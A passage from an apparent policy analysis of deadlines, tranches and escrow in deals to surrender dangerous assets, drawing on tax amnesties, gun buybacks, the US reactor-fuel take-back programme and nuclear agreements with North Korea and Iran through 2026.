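
However, the test leaves out any value that the asset has later. That is reasonable if the payer will ban or seize the asset when the window closes, but otherwise a holder that waits and gets no better offer still has the asset. If the asset would then be worth W, waiting is worth u + d(rB' + (1 − r)W). If W is 50, the holder waits once r passes about 0.71. If the asset brings in 10 a year forever, W is 100, and the holder waits if there is any chance of the better offer. A deadline therefore puts much more pressure on the holder if refusing means losing the asset.

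A one-time offer of 100 is no more persuasive than a permanent offer of 100 if the holder's asset has a steady value. The holder accepts either offer if the asset brings in less than 10 a year and rejects both if it brings in more. A deadline changes the decision only if the holder has put off the paperwork or is waiting for something, such as a better price or a clearer idea of whether it will need the asset.

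Each extension gives holders a reason to raise r. Suppose a holder thinks the payer is equally likely to be strict, reopening 10 percent of closed offers, or lenient, reopening 90 percent. The table uses the first example, in which the asset has no later value.

| Times the payer has reopened the offer | Chance that the payer is lenient | r | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | Accept |
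| 1 | 90% | 82% | Accept, barely |
| 2 | 99% | 89% | Wait |

The reason for an extension matters too. If a storm closed the only port, even a strict payer might reopen the offer, say 60 percent of the time, so one such extension would raise r only to 58 percent. A payer that has to extend should give a reason that holders can check and that is unlikely to recur.

### Tax amnesties

The best-studied one-time offers are tax amnesties, which give tax evaders a limited period to pay what they owe with reduced or no penalties. In *Amnesty, Enforcement, and Tax Policy*, Leonard and Zeckhauser (1987) suggested that an amnesty could be useful when it leads into tougher enforcement. Evaders can pay before the penalties rise, and the government then has more public support for punishing those who don't. Tougher enforcement lowers W in the waiting test.

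Stella (1991) was more sceptical in *An Economic Analysis of Tax Amnesties*. Someone who cheated after weighing the risk of getting caught has little reason to come forward unless that risk has changed. If taxpayers expect further amnesties, they also have more reason to cheat, much as the refrigerant plants made more waste when they expected payment for burning it.

The later evidence mostly supports the sceptics. Alm and Beck (1993) found that a 1985 amnesty in Colorado had no lasting effect on tax revenue. Luitel and Sobel (2007) found that repeated amnesties in American states tended to bring in less and to reduce revenue in the long run. But states may repeat amnesties because they are short of money, so some of the weak revenue could be a cause of the amnesties rather than a result. In laboratory experiments, where that problem doesn't arise, Alm, McKee and Beck (1990) found that compliance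 fell after an amnesty unless enforcement became stricter at the same time.

Repeated surrender offers should do less damage than repeated tax amnesties to the behaviour of those that have already accepted, because taxes fall due every year but a state can give up the same uranium only once. Holders that haven't yet accepted have the same reason as tax evaders to wait for another offer.

### Gun buybacks

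Gun buybacks also show how people respond to time limits, although owners usually face prosecution if they keep the guns. Australia banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns after a mass shooting in April 1996, and paid owners to hand them in over twelve months from that October. It collected more than 640,000 guns. Leigh and Neill (2010) estimate in *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?* that this was around a fifth of all the guns in the country. Nobody knows what share of the banned guns was handed in, because some states hadn't registered rifles. A three-month amnesty in 2017 brought in about 57,000 more firearms without payment, so the first buyback had not collected all the unwanted or illegal guns.

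New Zealand's window was shorter, from July to 20 December 2019, and brought in about 56,000 banned guns. Estimates of how many banned guns were in the country ranged from roughly 55,000 to more than 170,000, so owners may have handed in nearly all of them or only about a third. Returns sped up in the closing weeks, which suggests the deadline prompted owners to act, but they might have handed in their guns without one.

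Canada banned about 1,500 gun models in May 2020 and protected existing owners from prosecution until April 2022. It later moved that date to October 2023, then October 2025, then October 2026. The early extensions are weak evidence of whether owners were willing to sell, because the government hadn't yet set up a way for individuals to do so. But owners learned from them that the date could move. A trial in Nova Scotia in late 2025 collected 25 guns, though officials had planned for 200. In January 2026 the government opened a national sign-up period that ran to the end of March, with money for about 136,000 guns on a first-come, first-served basis. Official and industry estimates of the number of banned guns had ranged from about 150,000 to more than 500,000.

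### The American offer to take back reactor fuel

The longest record of a surrender offer with a deadline concerns research reactors, which make medical isotopes and test materials. From the 1950s the United States supplied many of them with highly enriched uranium (HEU) and took back the used fuel. In 1978 it began persuading operators to switch to low-enriched uranium (LEU). The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision for the Final Environmental Impact Statement* (1996) says these conversions were expensive and generally left reactors less capable and costlier to run. Operators said from the start that they would give up HEU only if the United States kept taking their used fuel, which spared them from dealing with the radioactive waste themselves.

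The first version of this offer expired at the end of 1988 for HEU fuel and at the end of 1992 for LEU fuel, according to *History of the U.S. Origin Program and its Current End State* (Galan and Jackson, 2019). Apart from a few urgent shipments, the United States accepted no HEU fuel for more than seven years while it discussed a renewal and studied the environmental effects. Several operators began to run out of storage space. They could shut down, build more storage, which local rules often forbade, or send the fuel to overseas reprocessing plants, which extracted the HEU and put it back on the market. The plants couldn't process the new LEU fuel, so operators that had converted to it, as the United States wanted, had a worse waste problem than those that hadn't. Keeping to the deadline therefore gave them a reason to go back to weapons-usable fuel.

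The new offer opened on 13 May 1996. It covered fuel that reactors had already used or would use within ten years, and allowed three more years for the fuel to cool and travel. The Department of Energy expected up to about 22,700 fuel elements from 41 countries, containing 19.2 metric tons of uranium. It set several conditions:

- An operator still using HEU had to sign an agreement with a schedule for converting. The department refused fuel from any reactor that could convert but wouldn't agree to.
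- Operators with both kinds of fuel had to send the HEU first, unless the LEU fuel was deteriorating.
- Reactors that started up after the offer opened couldn't take part.
- Operators in rich countries paid a fee and, as the Department of Energy's *Foreign Research Reactor Spent Nuclear Fuel* specifies, their own shipping costs. The United States paid for everyone else.

The Department of Energy had considered a five-year window and an indefinite one for highly enriched uranium. Five years was unlikely to give operators enough time to arrange their own disposal, so some might refuse to convert. An indefinite offer would give other countries too little incentive to develop alternatives. Ten years was a compromise with "a definite cut-off point".

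By late 2004, with less than two years left to use eligible fuel, the Department of Energy had received only about 35 percent of the amount it had estimated in 1996. The department's *Revision of the Record of Decision for a Nuclear Weapons Nonproliferation Policy* (2004) says this was because some countries had used their fuel more slowly than expected, some had made other arrangements for it, and technical problems had delayed new low-enriched uranium fuels. The department moved both deadlines back ten years, to May 2016 for using fuel and May 2019 for delivering it.

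Even 35 percent looks too high. The country figures in the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Supplement Analysis for the Foreign Research Reactor Spent Nuclear Fuel Acceptance Program* (2004) add up to 6,700 fuel elements received out of 22,743 expected, or 29 percent. The share rises to 35 percent if France and Belgium, which were expected to send 3,728 elements and had sent none, are left out. By weight of uranium, the share was 16 percent. Chile and Uruguay had sent as many elements as the department expected, while Canada had sent 84 out of 2,831.

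Low uptake can also have causes other than refusal. Some of the missing fuel elements were never available to collect, because reactors that run less produce less used fuel. Others went to reprocessing plants, which was a loss for the programme if the HEU returned to the market.

### Why the first extension was hard to avoid

Delays in developing new fuel left some operators without a good way to meet the deadline. The available LEU fuel, uranium-silicide, was difficult to dispose of outside the United States, and the main remaining commercial plant, at La Hague in France, accepted only a limited quantity. A newer uranium-molybdenum fuel would have solved the problem, because La Hague could process it. Reactor trials to qualify a medium-density version were due in 2001, but a patent dispute delayed them, and test fuel then failed in Russia, Belgium and France in 2003. After these failures,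 the National Nuclear Security Administration expected to wait until at least the end of 2010.

An operator that converted to silicide fuel in 2005 would soon have had waste that nobody was sure to take. Enforcing the 2006 deadline would have penalised it for doing what the United States asked, as the lapse after 1988 had done. The extension was a reasonable response to a delay that operators couldn't control. It is less clear that it needed to be ten years, since the agency had also studied a five-year extension, which would have let operators use the fuel until May 2011 and deliver it until May 2014.

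Australia also needed an exception, because its new research reactor would start up after the 1996 cut-off for new reactors. The old one was due to close in 2006, and closing it without a replacement would have disrupted the country's supply of medical isotopes. The new reactor's designers had planned to use uranium-molybdenum fuel, but the reactor would have to run on silicide fuel until about 2012. The Australian regulator was unlikely to license it without a firm plan for the waste. The United States agreed to take the silicide fuel.

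Even with this exception, Australia's total rose only 96 elements above the 1996 estimate, because the old reactor had used less fuel than expected. The exception weakens the rule against new reactors, which is meant to stop anyone from building one with the take-back offer in mind. But the agency justified it on three grounds that few other holders could claim together: the new reactor replaced an eligible one, Australia is too far from other suppliers to import some short-lived isotopes, and Australia had contributed staff and money to developing the new fuel.

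### From a deadline to case-by-case exemptions

Cost kept some willing holders out even when they had time. Insurers had begun to demand extra cover for shipments, which cost about $50,000 per participant, and one reactor operator in a rich country refused to join a shipment unless someone reimbursed it. The Department of Energy's *Revised Record of Decision for the Environmental Impact Statement* (2008) let the United States take ownership of fuel from rich countries before it reached an American port, so that American liability cover could apply sooner. Poorer countries had had this option since July 1996. The department's *Revised Record of Decision for the Environmental Impact Statement* (2009), issued in January, widened the programme again to include some fuel containing uranium from other countries.

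The US programme for accepting spent fuel from foreign research reactors set deadlines of May 2016 for using the fuel and May 2019 for delivering it. In December 2016, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) signed a policy allowing exemptions from the delivery deadline. The NNSA's *Supplement Analysis for the Foreign Research Reactor Spent Nuclear Fuel Acceptance Program* (2019) proposed extending the programme to 12 May 2029 through such exemptions. The Department of Energy's *EIS-0218-SA-08* (2019) announced the analysis on 6 May, six days before the delivery deadline.

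| Decision | Last date to use fuel | Last date to deliver it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy | No separate date | End of 1988 for HEU, end of 1992 for LEU | Policy expired |
| May 1996 | May 2006 | May 2009 | Give operators time to convert and find other disposal |
| December 2004 | May 2016 | May 2019 | Slower fuel use, other arrangements, delayed LEU fuels |
| Proposed in 2019 | Set case by case | May 2029 | Recover remaining HEU where there is a clear justification |

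The latest extension is much narrower than the 2004 one. An operator has to justify an exemption, for example by closing or converting an HEU reactor, or by showing that something outside its control stopped it from finishing on time. Removing a significant amount of HEU or separated plutonium also counts as a justification. Japan already had special terms under a 2014 agreement, which allowed the United States to accept up to 2,100 more elements from five Japanese reactors. NNSA planned to receive them until 2029.

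Galan and Jackson, who worked on the programme, wrote in October 2019 that it had "expired" and that the exemptions policy had extended part of it to 2029. Both statements are fair, but an operator hoping for another chance will probably pay more attention to the extension.

By then the programme had received 10,606 elements from 31 countries and Taiwan, 46 percent of what its planners had expected. Including deliveries projected up to 2029, the National Nuclear Security Administration put the total at 12,562 elements and 7 metric tons of uranium. Those totals are 55 percent of the expected elements but only 36 percent of the expected uranium.

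Deliveries also slowed after the first extension. They averaged about 840 elements a year up to April 2004 and about 250 a year afterwards. This may be because operators relaxed once they had ten more years, or because the early deliveries cleared a backlog that had built up after the earlier policy lapsed. Operators with full storage had strong reason to send their fuel early. Keeping it could force them to shut down, so their u in the waiting test was low or even negative. None of the official explanations mentions operators waiting for better terms, and the terms on offer didn't improve much. The programme is therefore only weak evidence that each extension made holders more willing to wait, though it is good evidence that deadlines slip when holders can't meet them.

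### Choosing a time limit

The main designs deal with different causes of delay.

| Design | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hard deadline | The holder can act in time and will lose something by refusing | The payer will be tempted to reopen the offer |
| Falling price | The holder can act now but expects another offer | It penalises holders that are willing but slow |
| Reward for the first to accept | Several holders each fear that another will accept first | It does nothing with a single holder |
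| Standing offer | Nobody can predict when the holder will be ready | The payer's costs have no end date |

A falling price is often easier to believe than a hard deadline. In the first example, if a second offer of 100 is certain, waiting is worth 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100, so the holder gains nothing by it. If the second offer is 90, the holder loses 9 by waiting. The payer only has to convince others that it won't pay more for the dangerous material later, not that it will leave the material behind. That promise is still hard to keep if the last tranche matters most.

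Competition authorities reward the first cartel member to confess. In the United States, only that member can get full immunity from prosecution. The European Union also gives immunity to the first, then reduces the fines of later firms that bring useful evidence, by 30 to 50 percent for the next one and by less for those after it. Cartel members race to confess because one confession exposes the others. One country's surrender of uranium doesn't usually endanger another country that keeps its own, so a payer has to create the pressure to be first, for example with a limited fund.

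Suppose two holders each want 100 and the fund contains 150. If one accepts now, the other can get only 50 next year, so waiting is worth 10 + 0.9 × 50 = 55 to it if its asset has no later value. Both therefore have a reason to hurry, but if both accept at once, the fund is 50 short. And if the slower holder has a use for its asset, it may turn down the 50 and keep the asset. A bonus for early acceptance, on top of a price that everyone can get, avoids these problems. It could also help when a payer needs every firm in an industry to sign, because it gives firms a reason not to hold out for the last and most valuable place.

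A standing offer suits holders whose circumstances change unpredictably, for example when a reactor might close or a government might fall. If the price stays the same, holders have no reason to wait for a better one. But the payer has to keep staff, storage and money ready for years, and the holder may never feel pressure to decide.

Any deadline backfires if a willing holder can't meet it, because the holder may give up on the exchange and go back to the dangerous option, as reactor operators threatened to do after 1988. Some holders can't act until a replacement exists. The Department of Energy reports that two of the three reactor cores at a Kyoto University facility needed a new kind of uranium-molybdenum fuel before they could convert. A deadline would not have made the research succeed sooner. The Department's *U.S. and Japan remove all highly enriched uranium from additional research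 reactor* reports that all of the facility's HEU has since been removed.

The payer may not be ready either. In 2019, the national laboratory in Idaho that stored one common type of research-reactor fuel couldn't accept more, and Galan and Jackson thought this might continue for the foreseeable future. An operator with that fuel could have met every condition and still had nowhere to send it.

A payer can avoid much of this by setting separate dates for signing up and for delivering. The signing date can be early and strict, because signing takes little equipment. The delivery date can depend on events both sides can check, such as a replacement fuel passing its tests or a storage site opening, and can be extended for as long as the payer is late. The 1996 offer did part of this by allowing three years for transport and requiring a conversion schedule, but it fixed the final dates before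 anyone knew when the new fuel would work. If the contract had tied those dates to the fuel tests, the 2004 delay would have followed from the original terms, and operators would have had less reason to think that Washington changes its terms easily.

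## Ordering the steps of the exchange

Two governments can agree on what uranium one will give up, what it will receive in return and the deadline, and still fail to agree on who goes first. The side that delivers first can be cheated, because no court can force a state to hand over uranium or lift sanctions. The two sides therefore have to arrange the steps so that neither ever gains much by stopping partway.

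### Ways to share the risk

| Device | How it works | Whom it mainly protects | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tranches | Each side delivers a part, then waits for the other's matching part | Both | Nothing follows the last part |
| Escrow | A third party holds the benefit and pays it out when a verifier confirms the surrender | Both | The payer may be able to pressure the third party |
| Freeze before removal | The holder stops production but keeps what it has while talks continue | The payer | The holder can restart |
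| Waivers instead of repeal | The payer suspends sanctions for fixed periods and leaves the law in place | The payer | Companies may not invest if the relief could lapse in months |
| Snapback | Sanctions return almost automatically if the holder breaks the terms | The payer | The holder may retaliate |
| Third-party custody | Another country or an agency looks after the surrendered material | Both | The custodian has interests of its own |

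It helps to exchange steps that are equally easy to undo. A holder can restart a frozen plant quickly, and a payer can cancel a waiver just as fast, so trading a freeze for a waiver leaves both sides roughly where they began if the deal fails. A holder that ships its uranium abroad can't easily get it back, so it can reasonably ask for something equally hard to reverse, such as cash or the repeal of a sanctions law.

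Iran's interim agreement with six world powers in November 2013 combined several of these methods. Iran limited its enrichment and diluted or converted its uranium enriched to 20 percent. In return, it received $4.2 billion of its frozen oil income in eight instalments over six months. Two of the instalments depended on inspectors confirming that the dilution was on schedule. The main sanctions stayed in place, which gave Iran a reason to negotiate a fuller deal.

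Escrow works only if the custodian releases the money as agreed. In September 2023, as part of a prisoner exchange, the United States let $6 billion of Iranian money move from South Korea to Qatar, where Iran could spend it on humanitarian goods. After Hamas attacked Israel that October, the United States and Qatar reportedly agreed to deny Iran access, although Iran had already released the prisoners. In June 2026 negotiators discussed using Iranian funds in Qatar in much the same way, according to Axios' *What's in the Iran deal Trump says he's ready to sign*. After what happened in 2023, Iran had good reason to think the United States could block its access to money held in Qatar.

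### Splitting 440 kilograms into ten tranches

Suppose Iran agrees to give up 440 kilograms of its uranium enriched to 60 percent in exchange for $20 billion of its frozen assets. Iranian officials have claimed that the country's frozen assets total at least $100 billion, but other estimates are far lower, according to *Trump says no Iran deal* (Croucher, 2026).

In a single exchange, the side that goes first risks everything it is trading. With ten tranches, each of 44 kilograms and $2 billion, it risks only a tenth of that in each round. If the payer goes first and Iran stops after the third payment, Iran has received $6 billion and given up 88 kilograms. The payer has lost $2 billion, compared with the $20 billion it could have lost in a single exchange.

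The last tranche is the hard one, as Fearon's model implied. Iran could still build about one weapon after giving up 90 percent of its stock, because the last tranche contains 26.4 kilograms of uranium-235, just over the IAEA's 25-kilogram threshold.

Smaller tranches don't solve this problem. If Iran handed over its stock in a hundred tranches of 4.4 kilograms, the 91st would take the stock below the IAEA's threshold, and Iran would be most reluctant to hand over that one. The threshold is approximate, so nobody could say exactly which tranche was decisive, but it would be one near the end.

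The last round can also undermine the earlier ones. Suppose each 44 kilograms is worth $1.5 billion to Iran, each completed tranche leaves it $0.5 billion better off, and the payer goes first in every round. In the tenth round, Iran has nothing more to earn, so once paid, it is $1.5 billion better off keeping the uranium than handing it over. A payer that foresees this won't make the tenth payment. The ninth round then becomes the last, and the same reasoning rules out each earlier payment, including the first. Real governments seldom reason this far ahead, and they also care about their reputations. Even so, the temptation to stop grows as fewer rounds remain.

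The payer can deal with this by holding back part of the price. It could make ten payments of $1.8 billion and put the other $2 billion in escrow, to be released to Iran once a verifier confirmed that all the uranium was gone. Stopping in any round would then cost Iran at least $2 billion, more than the $1.5 billion it would gain by keeping that round's uranium.

If the last 44 kilograms is worth $5 billion to Iran, the escrow has to be larger. Ten payments of $1.4 billion with $6 billion in escrow would work and still total $20 billion. But Iran would be selling the early tranches for slightly less than they were worth to it, so it would have to trust the escrow from the first day. And if Iran wants to keep the last bomb's worth because it fears an attack, the final step probably needs a security guarantee as well as money.

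### The order of steps in three deals

| | North Korea, 1994 | Iran, 2015 | Iran, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder's first steps | Freeze its plutonium plants and let inspectors watch them | Ship out uranium, remove centrifuges, disable a reactor | Reopen the Strait of Hormuz and leave its nuclear programme as it was |
| Payer's first steps | Supply fuel oil and start work on two reactors | Keep up modest interim relief, then lift the main sanctions once inspectors confirm Iran's steps | End a naval blockade, allow oil sales, make frozen funds available |
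| Left until later | Full inspections, removal of used fuel, dismantling, completion of the reactors | Permanent repeal of American sanctions | Dilution of the uranium, an end to all sanctions |
| How long it lasted | Eight years | A little over two years before the United States left | Less than a month |

### North Korea and the Agreed Framework

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon that produced plutonium, one of the two main bomb materials, and a plant for extracting the plutonium from used fuel. It was also building two larger reactors. It agreed to freeze all of these facilities under IAEA monitoring. In return, an international consortium led by the United States, South Korea and Japan would deliver 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year and build two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making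 bomb material, with a target date of 2003.

The later steps depended on one another. Once a significant portion of the reactor project was complete, North Korea had to satisfy inspectors about the plutonium it had made before 1994, and only then would it receive the key nuclear parts. Its used fuel would start leaving the country as those parts arrived, and it would finish dismantling its old plants when the new reactors were complete. In theory, this protected both sides, because neither had to give up its most valuable asset early. It also delayed every serious North Korean concession until a multibillion-dollar construction project was well under way.

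The project soon fell behind schedule. The consortium and North Korea took until December 1995 to agree on a supply contract, and builders didn't pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. Fuel oil often arrived late, partly because Congress was reluctant to pay for it, and the United States kept most of its trade restrictions until 2000. North Korea landed a submarine crew on the South Korean coast in 1996 and fired a long-range missile over Japan in 1998. Each side could excuse its own delays by pointing to the other's conduct.

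In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and said North Korean officials had admitted it. North Korea denied this. The consortium suspended oil shipments, and in December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and restarted the Yongbyon reactor the next month. About 8,000 used fuel rods, containing enough plutonium for several bombs, were still at Yongbyon. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

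The American view is that North Korea cheated by opening a second route to a bomb while the United States was giving it benefits to close the first. The North Korean view is that the United States never meant to deliver the reactors or normal relations, and proved it when President Bush named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil" in January 2002. Both views are partly right. North Korea did get centrifuges from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a large enrichment plant, though this doesn't show how advanced the work was in 2002. But the reactors were already years late when the United States accused North Korea of cheating.

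Reordering the steps would not have exposed the secret enrichment, because the deal's timetable covered Yongbyon and the enrichment programme was elsewhere. The order did make the deal's collapse more damaging. The fuel rods stayed in North Korea for eight years because their removal had to wait for the reactors, so North Korea could resume making plutonium within months. The deal could have tied their removal to something quicker, such as fuel oil deliveries, although North Korea would presumably have asked for much more oil.

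The response to the suspected cheating made this worse. North Korea was still observing the freeze at Yongbyon, and stopping the oil removed the only benefit it was still receiving in return. A smaller penalty, such as halting work on the reactors, might have kept the freeze in place while the two sides argued about enrichment, but it might also have shown North Korea that it would be punished only lightly for cheating.

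### The 2015 deal with Iran

Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran took its largest steps before it received the main sanctions relief. It put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage under IAEA monitoring and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. In December 2015 it shipped more than 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia in return for natural uranium. The IAEA confirmed on 16 January 2016 that Iran had done everything required, and the United Nations, the European Union and the United States lifted or waived their nuclear sanctions that day.

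Iran took a risk by going first, but two features of the deal reduced it. The states offering sanctions relief had already agreed that it would follow from the IAEA's finding, so it didn't have to be renegotiated once the uranium was gone. Iran also kept its centrifuges in the country and could restart them if those states broke their word. This made the surrender easier to reverse, which was a drawback for the other states and probably part of the reason Iran accepted.

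In return, the countries offering sanctions relief had a snapback clause. Any of them still in the deal could complain to the UN Security Council that Iran had seriously broken it. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a single Western power could bring the sanctions back even if Russia and China objected. Normally, either of those two could have vetoed new sanctions.

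Iran had no comparable clause. When President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within its limits. Iran couldn't get back the uranium it had sent to Russia. It kept to the limits for another year, then exceeded them in stages and reached 60 percent enrichment in 2021. The United States tried to use the snapback clause in 2020, but almost every other member of the Security Council replied that the United States had given up that right by leaving the deal.

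Better ordering wouldn't have prevented the American withdrawal from the Iran deal. Both sides had completed the opening exchange, and a new president didn't want the deal. But the order limited the damage to the countries that had provided the benefits. Iran took years to rebuild the uranium stock it had shipped away, whereas North Korea still had its fuel rods when its deal failed.

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. According to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, they did so because Iran had not entered direct talks with the United States, resumed full cooperation with the IAEA, or accounted for its near-weapons-grade uranium. In September, Iran and the IAEA reached an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections. After the sanctions returned late that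 month, Iran stopped carrying out the agreement, though inspectors continued to visit some undamaged sites.

Snapback worked as its drafters intended, but the states that had granted sanctions relief still ended up with weaker inspections. The clause's design was partly to blame for the timing. It expired in October 2025, so the Europeans had to use it that autumn, just as inspectors were regaining some access. If the clause had lasted as long as Iran's main obligations, they could have waited and kept the threat available. It is less clear that Iran would have opened the bombed sites in response.

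### What Iran and the United States signed in June 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping, and in April the United States began a blockade of Iranian ports. Pakistan and Qatar mediated, and on 17 June Presidents Trump and Pezeshkian signed a 14-paragraph memorandum, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). According to Turan's *US, Iran signed deal to end war, reopen Strait of Hormuz* (2026), a senior American official had told reporters two days earlier that Trump, his vice president and the speaker of Iran's parliament had already signed it.

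The memorandum, published in full in Geo News' *Text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding released by US* (2026), divides the exchange into two stages. In the first, both sides would stop fighting and Iran would let commercial ships through the strait, free of charge for 60 days. The United States would end its blockade within 30 days, in steps that outsiders could count and in proportion to the shipping that Iran restored. It would also immediately issue waivers for Iranian oil exports, and make Iran's frozen funds available.

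The second stage was a negotiation of up to 60 days, which both sides could agree to extend. They would settle a schedule for ending all sanctions, a plan worth at least $300 billion for rebuilding Iran, and a way of dealing with the enriched uranium, which would at minimum be down-blended on site under IAEA supervision. In the meantime, Iran would keep its nuclear programme as it was, and the United States would impose no new sanctions and send no additional forces.

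*US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by WCCB Charlotte, criticised this order. The 2015 deal lifted the oil sanctions only at its conclusion, whereas under the memorandum this leverage was given up at the start of the talks. Iran's oil exports earned more than $46 billion in 2024, so 60 days at that rate would bring in about $7.6 billion.

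That criticism is fair but slightly overstated. Reopening the strait was a real concession, since about a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas had passed through it before the war. The United States could cancel the waivers, though it couldn't recover what Iran had already earned. An American official quoted in IBTimes Australia's *US Releases 14-Point Memorandum of Understanding with Iran on Nuclear Issues* compared the arrangement to a dial, with more relief for better behaviour. But nobody had agreed how much relief Iran would earn by diluting 44 kilograms or by admitting an inspector.

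The clause on frozen funds was worse, because the two sides hadn't settled who would go first. According to Axios, Iran had insisted on receiving some money at signing, while the United States wanted to release it in tranches as Iran complied. In the final text, the funds would become fully available "upon the implementation of this MOU", under procedures that the two sides would agree on during the negotiations. But another paragraph allowed negotiations on a final deal to begin only after the release of funds had started so, read literally, neither the talks nor the release could start first.

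Each side read the clause in its own favour. According to Turan, American officials said that they would release money in phases tied to "verifiable milestones", and that no country had released any so far. Tehran said that final talks would start only after the blockade ended and the funds were released, according to Iran International's *World leaders welcome Iran-US deal, back path to final agreement* (2026). A small automatic first payment, on a fixed date and from a named account, could have kept each side from waiting for the other to act first, at little cost.

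The nuclear freeze had no baseline. When the presidents signed, inspectors hadn't verified Iran's enriched uranium for about a year (Financial Express, *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?*), so they couldn't tell whether Iran was leaving its programme unchanged. The first stage didn't require Iran to let them check. Within a week, Trump said that Iran had agreed to nuclear inspections, while Tehran said it had no plans to allow any at the damaged sites (Shalvey, 2026, *IAEA visits to Iran have not been planned, Iranian official says*).

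American officials said they had further understandings with Iran, which they called "gentleman's agreements". Some were in writing, but Iran had signed none of them, according to Gulf News' *Tougher post-MoU talks between US and Iran*. Vice President JD Vance said the United States would reward conduct, not words. That rule is sensible for releasing tranches, but it works only if both sides know which conduct earns the reward.

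### How the memorandum fell apart

The ceasefire broke down about two weeks after the deal was announced. The United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the strait and struck back. Negotiators still met in Doha on 30 June and 1 July, the Arms Control Association reports. A week later Trump declared the memorandum over but did not rule out further contacts, according to Абрамович's Ukrainian-language report *Трамп заявив про кінець угоди з Іраном*. The United States suspended its blockade on 18 June and resumed it on 13 July, according to *Трамп отказывается от сделки с Ираном, а Тегеран готовится прорвать блокаду США* in the Russian magazine Эксперт.

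Iran got 25 days without a blockade, and shipping through the strait began to recover. Iran was still demanding its frozen assets in December, which suggests it had received little or none of the money. The down-blending never began, because it depended on a second agreement that the two sides never reached.

Politics in both countries worked against the deal. Iran's supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, allowed the signing but said he had a "different view" of what the memorandum should contain. *Tehran's familiar battle lines return over deal with US* (Turani, 2026) reports that militant groups chanted death threats against the negotiators and that some in the Revolutionary Guards considered a nuclear freeze and the return of inspectors unacceptable. On the day he signed, Trump said the United States would go back to dropping bombs if he didn't like the memorandum.

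The fighting at sea ended the memorandum, and a better order of nuclear steps wouldn't have stopped that fighting. But the order made the nuclear talks more fragile than necessary, because they could continue only while both sides kept to the ceasefire and the shipping terms. A drone attack on a ship could therefore stop the talks about uranium. If the first stage had included inspections, the United States might at least have learned something about the stockpile during those 25 days. But Iran might well have refused, and the United States might then have had to choose between opening the strait and pressing for inspections.

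The 60 days ran out in mid-August. In late August Trump rejected a return to the deal (Hilotin, *Trump shuts the door on Iran deal*). Iran proposed a new plan in September, which Sergie (2026) describes in *Iran presents US with roadmap to end the war* as an echo of the June terms. Mediators later helped shorten the plan's timetable from seven days to two. Iran's foreign minister said the United States would act on the first day and the strait would reopen on the second (Arab News, *Tehran has shared with Qatari, Pakistani mediators two-day plan to reopen Hormuz*).

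A Qatari version in November added a nuclear step. According to Sky News Arabia's *خطة اليومين.. أكسيوس يكشف بنود اتفاق محتمل مع إيران*, on the first day the United States would lift the blockade and release some of the frozen money, while Iran formally invited inspectors to the bombed sites. The strait would reopen on the second day, and nuclear talks would follow. This would have brought the IAEA in much earlier than the June memorandum did, but Iran could have issued the invitation and then delayed the visit once the blockade had ended. It would have been safer for the United States to lift the blockade in stages and complete the last stage only after the first inspection was finished.

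Shortening the timetable from seven days to two left less time for something to go wrong. It didn't settle the disagreement about the order of the steps, because Washington wanted nuclear concessions from the start and Tehran wanted the blockade and economic pressure lifted first.

### The missing uranium

On 13 November 2026 the IAEA reported that it still couldn't verify where Iran's 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium was or what condition it was in. It also didn't know where another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material was, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency had lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record from seals, cameras and visits that shows where declared material is. It could no longer conclude that Iran hadn't diverted any of the material.

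Inspectors should normally verify such highly enriched material every month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). By November they had missed about seventeen months of these checks. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that their only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

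IAEA inspectors had also never visited an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. In September 2026 its board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

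The simple tranche plan fails in this case. Suppose Iran delivers 400 kilograms and reports that the other 40.9 lies under collapsed tunnels. The shortfall is only 9 percent of the stock, but it contains about 24.5 kilograms of uranium-235, almost exactly one bomb's worth by the IAEA's measure. A payer that had already released nine-tenths of the money would have little left to withhold while pressing for an answer. The first tranche of any new deal should therefore pay for an account of the whole stock, and the payer should hold back most of the money until inspectors have checked that account.

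Iran has reason to resist that order. Telling inspectors where the uranium is could also reveal to the United States and Israel where to bomb, and Iran has accused both of using the inspectors' authority as cover for their attacks. The State Department's offer of $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work gives Iran more reason to worry. Disclosure would itself be a surrender, because Iran would lose some of the protection it gets from hiding the material.

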